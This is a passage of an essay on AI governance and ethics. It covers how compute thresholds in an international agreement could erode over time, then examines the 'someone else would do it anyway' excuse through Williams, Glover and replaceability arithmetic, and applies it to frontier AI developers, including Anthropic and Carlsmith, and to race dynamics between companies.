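The new American rule on remote access starts at about 750 H100s, which suggests roughly the smallest cluster a government might try to track. A banned run would fit on a cluster smaller than that after a little over three years at the lowest rate, and after about 16 months at the highest. Newer chips would shorten these times. The agreement could lower its limit each year to keep up, but it would then cover more and more ordinary businesses and universities.

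The fastest efficiency gains may not last under an agreement, since they depend partly on the leading developers' own work. If those developers halted their large experiments, controls on compute would lose their effect more slowly. Governments could also restrict efficiency research, but that would be hard to enforce because a better training method can be short enough to send in an email.

A lead gives the side that is ahead some protection against cheating. If inspectors need three months to discover a secret project and American companies need two more to return to full speed, the United States would probably stay ahead with a six-month lead but not with a two-month one. China has no such margin and would have to trust the inspections more. It would also have reason to suspect that the United States wanted the agreement in order to stay ahead, especially if Washington kept tightening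 chip controls.

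## Whether it matters morally that someone else would do it

A developer could be correct about its rivals' ability, speed and carelessness and still not be morally entitled to build a dangerous system. The permission premise is that taking part is morally allowed if it makes the outcome better. For half a century, philosophers have argued about the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, mostly using weapons as their example.

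### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and would probably push the research faster. That is partly why he wants George to take the job.

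Consequentialists judge an act only by its results. Utilitarians are consequentialists who measure results by people's happiness or wellbeing. They would say George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would advance more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong, and he is also troubled that utilitarians would find it obvious.

In his second case, a traveller named Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 innocent people. The captain offers to free 19 of them if Jim shoots one. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it. He therefore accepts that it is sometimes permissible to do a terrible thing because others would otherwise do something worse, but objects to how utilitarians reach that conclusion.

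One objection is that utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill 20 people, but Jim won't have made them do it. Williams says the captain would be lying if he claimed that Jim had left him no alternative. By the same reasoning, if Ash stays out and Birch builds a careless system, Ash won't have made Birch build it.

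Williams also objects that utilitarians ask George to treat his opposition to these weapons as one preference among many, even though it may be one of the things his life is about. They tell him to set it aside because someone else's ambitions have changed which choice has the best consequences. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between George's deepest convictions and his actions.

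The obvious reply is that George would put his own moral purity ahead of the weapons' future victims. Williams discusses a version of this charge, which he calls squeamishness, and answers that George's revulsion expresses his judgement that the work is wrong, so it is more than an unpleasant feeling to weigh against other people's suffering. Telling George to discount the feeling assumes that utilitarianism is true.

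A better reply is that any reasonable morality sometimes asks people to act against their deepest commitments. Williams in effect concedes this about Jim, so the question is how much good an act must do to justify asking that. Slowing one laboratory a little may not be enough, but saving 19 people probably is. If a carelessly built system could kill everyone, the stakes in AI are closer to Jim's, or far higher. But Jim can see the people he would save, whereas Ash has only a forecast that its presence will help.

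The integrity objection is also weaker against Anthropic's founders than against George. They set up the company because they believe in building AI carefully, so building it fits their convictions. The objection has more force against an engineer who thinks nobody should build these systems yet but takes a job building them because someone else would otherwise fill it.

### When an act makes no difference

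In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. He points out that this would justify almost anything, since somebody will always take a job as a hired killer or a torturer. Even so, he thinks anyone who believes that only results matter will find the excuse hard to refute.

Glover first answers the related excuse that one person's contribution is too small to count. Suppose 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit steals one bowl of 100 beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice one missing bean, so each bandit tells himself he has harmed nobody. But the villagers go just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm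 to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

The principle applies to speeding up AI. If 20 companies each bring a dangerous system two weeks closer, together they take away about nine months in which people could have prepared. No company can dismiss its two weeks as nothing, just as none can dismiss its share of the risk in the dispute over marginal risk.

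But divisibility doesn't answer the excuse about replacement. If one bandit stays at home and another man takes his place, the villagers lose the same food. A consequentialist then has to look for other effects of refusing, and Glover finds several in the case of a scientist offered weapons work:

- The scientist could do something useful instead.
- Colleagues who respect the scientist may think better of weapons research if he accepts, and worse of it if he refuses on principle.
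- He can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite.
- If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he will have to deceive his employers for years, which may make him less honest elsewhere and cost him his self-respect.

The side effects of refusing aren't always enough to justify it. Glover imagines an obscure scientist with a large family, almost no chance of other work and no influence on anyone. In his case the side effects are slight, and the balance may favour accepting the job. By contrast, Glover says the philosopher Bertrand Russell could have made a great difference by refusing, because people paid attention to him.

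A leading AI company is more like Russell than like the obscure scientist. If Anthropic closed because it thought its own product too dangerous, newspapers around the world would report it, and employees and governments would have to ask why the other companies were continuing. Nobody knows whether this would slow the race, since rivals might simply hire Anthropic's staff. Still, a company that compares only the systems it would build with those its rivals would build ignores a large part of what its decision could affect.

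Many people would refuse even if taking part would lead to better results. Glover calls their rule the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie might come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Followers of the principle can agree that results matter, but they think it also matters who brings them about.

Glover rejects the principle for three reasons. When someone refuses in order to keep their own hands clean, other people usually suffer for it. The principle also assumes that doing harm is worse than deliberately allowing the same harm, which he doubts. And people who admire a refuser's character can easily conclude that the refusal was right. If Jim simply couldn't bring himself to shoot, Glover would see a fine quality that was too strong in him. He would be much less sympathetic if Jim said he had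 read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and was preserving his integrity by letting 19 people die whom he could have saved.

The third reason is good, but the second is as disputed as the principle it is used against. Most people think the locksmith who robs a house before a violent gang can has done something wrong, at least if he could have called the police. If doing harm were no worse than allowing it, he would have done nothing wrong.

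### The other job

Career advisers use a related idea called replaceability, which holds that the good someone does by taking a job is the difference between what they would achieve in it and what the next applicant would have achieved. People have used this idea to defend well-paid work in harmful industries, arguing that the firm would hire somebody anyway and a generous employee can donate the salary.

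The comparison is incomplete unless it includes what both people do next. Glover notes that someone who turns down weapons work for moral reasons will probably look for a useful project, while the other applicants may not choose their work by its usefulness at all. The full benefit of taking the job is

If George takes the job instead of his rival, the net benefit is the harm the rival would have done in it minus the harm George does in it, plus the good the rival does elsewhere minus the good George would have done elsewhere.

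Suppose George would do 6 units of harm in the laboratory and his rival would do 10. If George takes the job, he gives up the 3 units of good he would have done in another post, and the displaced rival does 1 unit of good elsewhere. The net benefit is then 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 units. But a zealous weapons chemist who loses one post may well find another. If the rival instead does 7 units of harm at a second laboratory, the sum becomes 4 − 3 − 7 = −6, and George has made things worse by taking the job.

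The rival may in turn displace a third chemist at the second laboratory. The loss there is then only the difference between what the rival does and what the third chemist would have done, plus the effect of whatever the third chemist does next. The loss is much larger if the second laboratory creates an extra post for the rival. AI companies that are short of good researchers would often create one, so a safety-minded engineer who takes a job at one company may be sending a less cautious engineer to a competitor.

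Replacement is rarely complete in any case. When someone refuses a job, the employer may have to offer more money to fill it, and at higher wages it hires fewer people. Suppose a 1 per cent rise in wages makes employers cut the number of posts by *a* per cent and draws *b* per cent more workers into the field. One refusal then reduces the number of people doing the work by

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.5, each refusal removes a quarter of a worker on average. If few people have the skills and *b* is only 0.25, each refusal removes two-thirds of a worker. So the excuse that someone else would do the work is weakest for the rare experts whom companies most want to hire.

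The argument is stronger for chips than for researchers. Factories can't quickly make many more or fewer of the most advanced chips, so if Ash stopped buying them, its rivals would soon buy nearly all of its share. A developer deciding whether to close has to consider both that its best researchers might be hard to replace and that its computing power would probably end up with its competitors.

### A dealer, a doctor and a factory

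Arms dealers use the excuse in its simplest form. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, said that if the country closed its defence industry, the result would be that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don't do it somebody else will* quotes him and replies that whoever does the harm is responsible for it, even if someone else was ready to do it. A young man who robs an old man is still guilty, even if another in his group was determined to rob the old man and he only got there first.

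The article also wrongly claims that consequentialists can't accept Blair's excuse, on the grounds that they hold any act with bad results to be wrong. Consequentialists judge an act by comparing it with the alternatives. But even they can say little in defense of a dealer who sells the same rifles to the same army at the same price that another dealer would. The victims gain nothing from his taking part, and the only clear benefit is his profit. He doesn't satisfy the condition in the permission premise, because the outcome is no better than if he had refused.

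Suppose a doctor works in a prison where the guards beat inmates. She treats the injured, keeps honest records and sometimes shames the guards into stopping. If she resigns, the governor will appoint a man who signs whatever he is given. Most people would think it is permissible for her to stay, and many would admire her for it. The prisoners are better off with her there, and she can ask them whether they want that.

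Their answer would change if the guards wanted her to say how much longer a prisoner could survive a beating. Answering might save a life, but she would be helping with the abuse, which the World Medical Association forbids doctors to do. She also has to consider whether her presence protects the prison, because a governor who can point to a respected doctor may find it easier to turn inspectors away. If she stays because each new cruelty is only slightly worse than the last, she may end up helping with things she would have refused on her first day.

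A safety researcher at a careless AI company is in much the same position as this doctor, who works in a prison that already exists. The founder of a new AI company is more like somebody who opens a second, gentler prison and hopes the first will copy it.

The hardest case involves a risk to people who haven't agreed to it. Birch plans to build a chemical plant beside a town of 10,000 people, with a 3 per cent chance of an explosion that would kill them all. Ash could get the site instead and build a plant with a 2 per cent chance of the same explosion. Expected deaths would fall from 300 to 200, and any resident forced to choose between the two would choose Ash.

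That preference isn't consent, because the residents may want no plant at all. A person who prefers a careful burglar to a violent one hasn't invited either. Ash could reply that a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who will probably die otherwise. The surgeon presumes consent because the operation lowers the patient's risk, and Ash's plant lowers the residents' risk too.

The comparison helps Ash only if it can't ask the residents. A surgeon with a conscious patient has to ask, and must accept a refusal. It also fails if Ash's plant doesn't replace Birch's. If both companies build, the chance of at least one explosion is

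1 − 0.97 × 0.98 = 4.9 per cent,

and the residents are worse off than with Birch alone. AI is usually like this second situation, because a careful company's system doesn't prevent its rivals from finishing theirs.

These are the features that seem to change people's verdicts:

| | Would someone else do it? | Is the result better? | Have those at risk agreed? | Did this person help create the pressure? |
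|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms dealer | probably | no | no | perhaps, by keeping the trade going |
| George | almost certainly | slightly | no | no |
| Prison doctor | yes | clearly | the prisoners can | no |
| Ash's plant, built instead of Birch's | yes | by a third | no | no |
| Frontier AI developer | for current systems, yes | disputed | no | in part |

Certainty and improvement depend on each other. If the chance that someone else would do the harm is *q*, taking part lowers the expected harm only when

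*q* > harm if I take part / harm if the other person does it.

If George would do 6 units of harm in the job and his rival would do 10, George must be more than 60 per cent sure that the rival would otherwise get the job for taking it to reduce expected harm. This ignores what each would do without the job. If George would do 9 units, he must be more than 90 per cent sure. Ash's plant passes the test if Birch is more than two-thirds likely to build. A small improvement therefore requires near-certainty about the rival, and the forecast may change, as it did for Rotblat, who left the Manhattan Project once he learned that Germany had given up its bomb project.

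A company whose products hurried its rivals may have good reason to stay and limit the damage, but it has a much weaker claim to profit from the race, or to describe the race as something it had no part in creating. Similarly, someone who starts a fire and owns the only ladder has a stronger duty than a passer-by to rescue the neighbours, but he can't ask for thanks or charge for the ladder.

### The debate about working at Anthropic

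Carlsmith said he moved to Anthropic because he wanted to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave, and thought he was unusually well suited to the work. He also expected to learn how frontier AI development works in practice, after years of writing about it from outside.

He doesn't think the decision depends on whether Anthropic as a whole does more good than harm. He knows people who do valuable safety work at organisations he considers much more likely to be harmful, and he thinks they are right to do it. This is the prison doctor's reasoning. It defends his working at Anthropic, but would not by itself justify founding or running the company.

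He gives AI a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future and says no developer has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He doesn't believe the benefits of superintelligence justify the present risk, and he thinks a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any company to try to build it. He thinks the only viable defence of trying is that someone else might build it anyway.

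Carlsmith also thinks that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk", and he supports efforts to prevent any company from doing so, including his employer, Anthropic. He thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should leave the race even if no other company does, and turn to campaigning or publishing its safety research, but he wishes he were more confident that it would.

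Anthropic is therefore exposing people to a danger that one of its employees, Carlsmith, says no company should be able to impose, and he helps because the alternative looks worse to him. His position is consistent, because a person can believe that a practice ought to be illegal and still take part to make it less harmful while it remains legal. But Carlsmith has to keep asking whether he is still making it less harmful, and he lists several things that could bias his answer, including his salary, his shares in the company and his colleagues' opinions. He says he will try to stay financially comfortable with leaving.

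Other people consider the calculation illegitimate. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects to developers risking everyone's lives. Mikhail Samin, a critic of Anthropic, told its staff in an online argument that professional ethics in any safety-critical field would forbid them to keep releasing more powerful models while their chief executive gives double-digit odds of catastrophe.

A defender in that discussion supposed that someone at Anthropic puts the chance of disaster at 15 per cent if Anthropic builds the first very powerful system and at 30 per cent if another company does. For such a person, it isn't obvious that Anthropic should stop. Samin's side answered that those two numbers leave out the chance that Anthropic comes first and the danger from companies that finish later. The break-even calculation for a new entrant also has to include both.

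One critic objected on different grounds, saying they would still tell someone who was killing them and their friends to stop, even if the killer's reason was that a worse killer would otherwise do it. The critic also argued that if several people are planning to murder Bob, none of them gains the right to murder him by using a method that is slightly less likely to work.

The defender replied that Anthropic isn't trying to kill anyone, and that a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who is already dying. Developers do hope for a good result, as the surgeon does and a murderer doesn't. But nobody has asked the people at risk, most of whom could say what they want, and in that respect Bob is the better comparison.

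The critics also have an argument that consequentialists can accept. People are bad at predicting the results of extreme acts, especially when they stand to gain money and power. A firm rule against racing to build something that could kill everyone may therefore lead to better results than judging each case separately. The defender's best answer is that a rule against murder works because nearly everyone follows it, but if only one company followed a rule against building AI, it might just hand the lead to the others. Countries with nuclear weapons give the same reason for not disarming alone.

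Neither side can settle this by common sense, which gives no clear answer when the careful party and the careless party both endanger everybody. It does seem clear that a company that makes the calculation anyway owes it to the public to publish its estimates of the danger, let outsiders check them, and ask governments to decide whether anyone may continue. Samin's side demanded something like this, and said that Anthropic should call for a ban that would cover Anthropic too. Amodei's proposed law on pacing the frontier would do only part of this.

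### If every developer makes the argument

Suppose three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, would each prefer that nobody built a dangerous system. Each builds one because it expects the other two to. Their predictions come true, but only because all three acted on them. Each can then cite the other two as proof that its own restraint would have been useless.

When companies build because others are building, they can add to the evidence for the argument, and how far this goes depends on how many others each company waits for. Suppose there are five companies. The first will build whatever happens, the second only if at least one other does, the third only if at least two do, and so on up to the fifth, which needs all four. Once the first starts, the rest follow one by one. If the first later stops, the fifth sees only three others building and stops too. The fourth then sees only two and stops,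 and so on until none are building.

Glover calls this kind of process a spiral, and his examples include a run on a currency. One developer stopping doesn't always lead the others to stop. If the last four developers each need to see only one other company building, nothing changes when the first leaves, because each of the four can still see three others. They can stop only by agreeing to stop together. And if the first developer thinks AI is safe, or doesn't care, it will carry on whatever they agree. The prediction that someone will build AI is then true even if the other four stop, though it may still be wrong about how soon.

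A traditional test is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If every developer that feared its rivals responded by building, the result would be the race that each says it wanted to avoid. Glover thinks the test is a poor guide for someone acting alone. A country that disarmed because it wished everyone would might be destroyed by one that hadn't. The philosopher David Lyons argued that the description of the act has to include what other people will actually do, and that the test then gives the same answer as asking only about one's own act. The test therefore gives Ash little reason to stop regardless of what the others do, but a much better reason to offer to stop if they will.

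Fairness gives Ash a further reason to keep such a bargain. Glover agrees that someone who stops helping to push a car wrongs the others, because they have to push harder. He sees no such wrong in staying home on election day, because it doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his paper, points out that people who care about fairness may object even when the shirker leaves nobody worse off. AI developers are more like the people pushing the car. If Cedar gave up customers to slow down and Ash kept building, Ash would profit directly from Cedar's restraint.

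A developer that builds dangerous AI only because others would has good reason to want that to change. It should support enforceable limits that also bind itself, say publicly what its rivals would have to do for it to stop, and avoid overstating how certain their plans are. A company that lobbies against such limits makes it more likely that others would build the AI anyway, which is its own excuse for building it.
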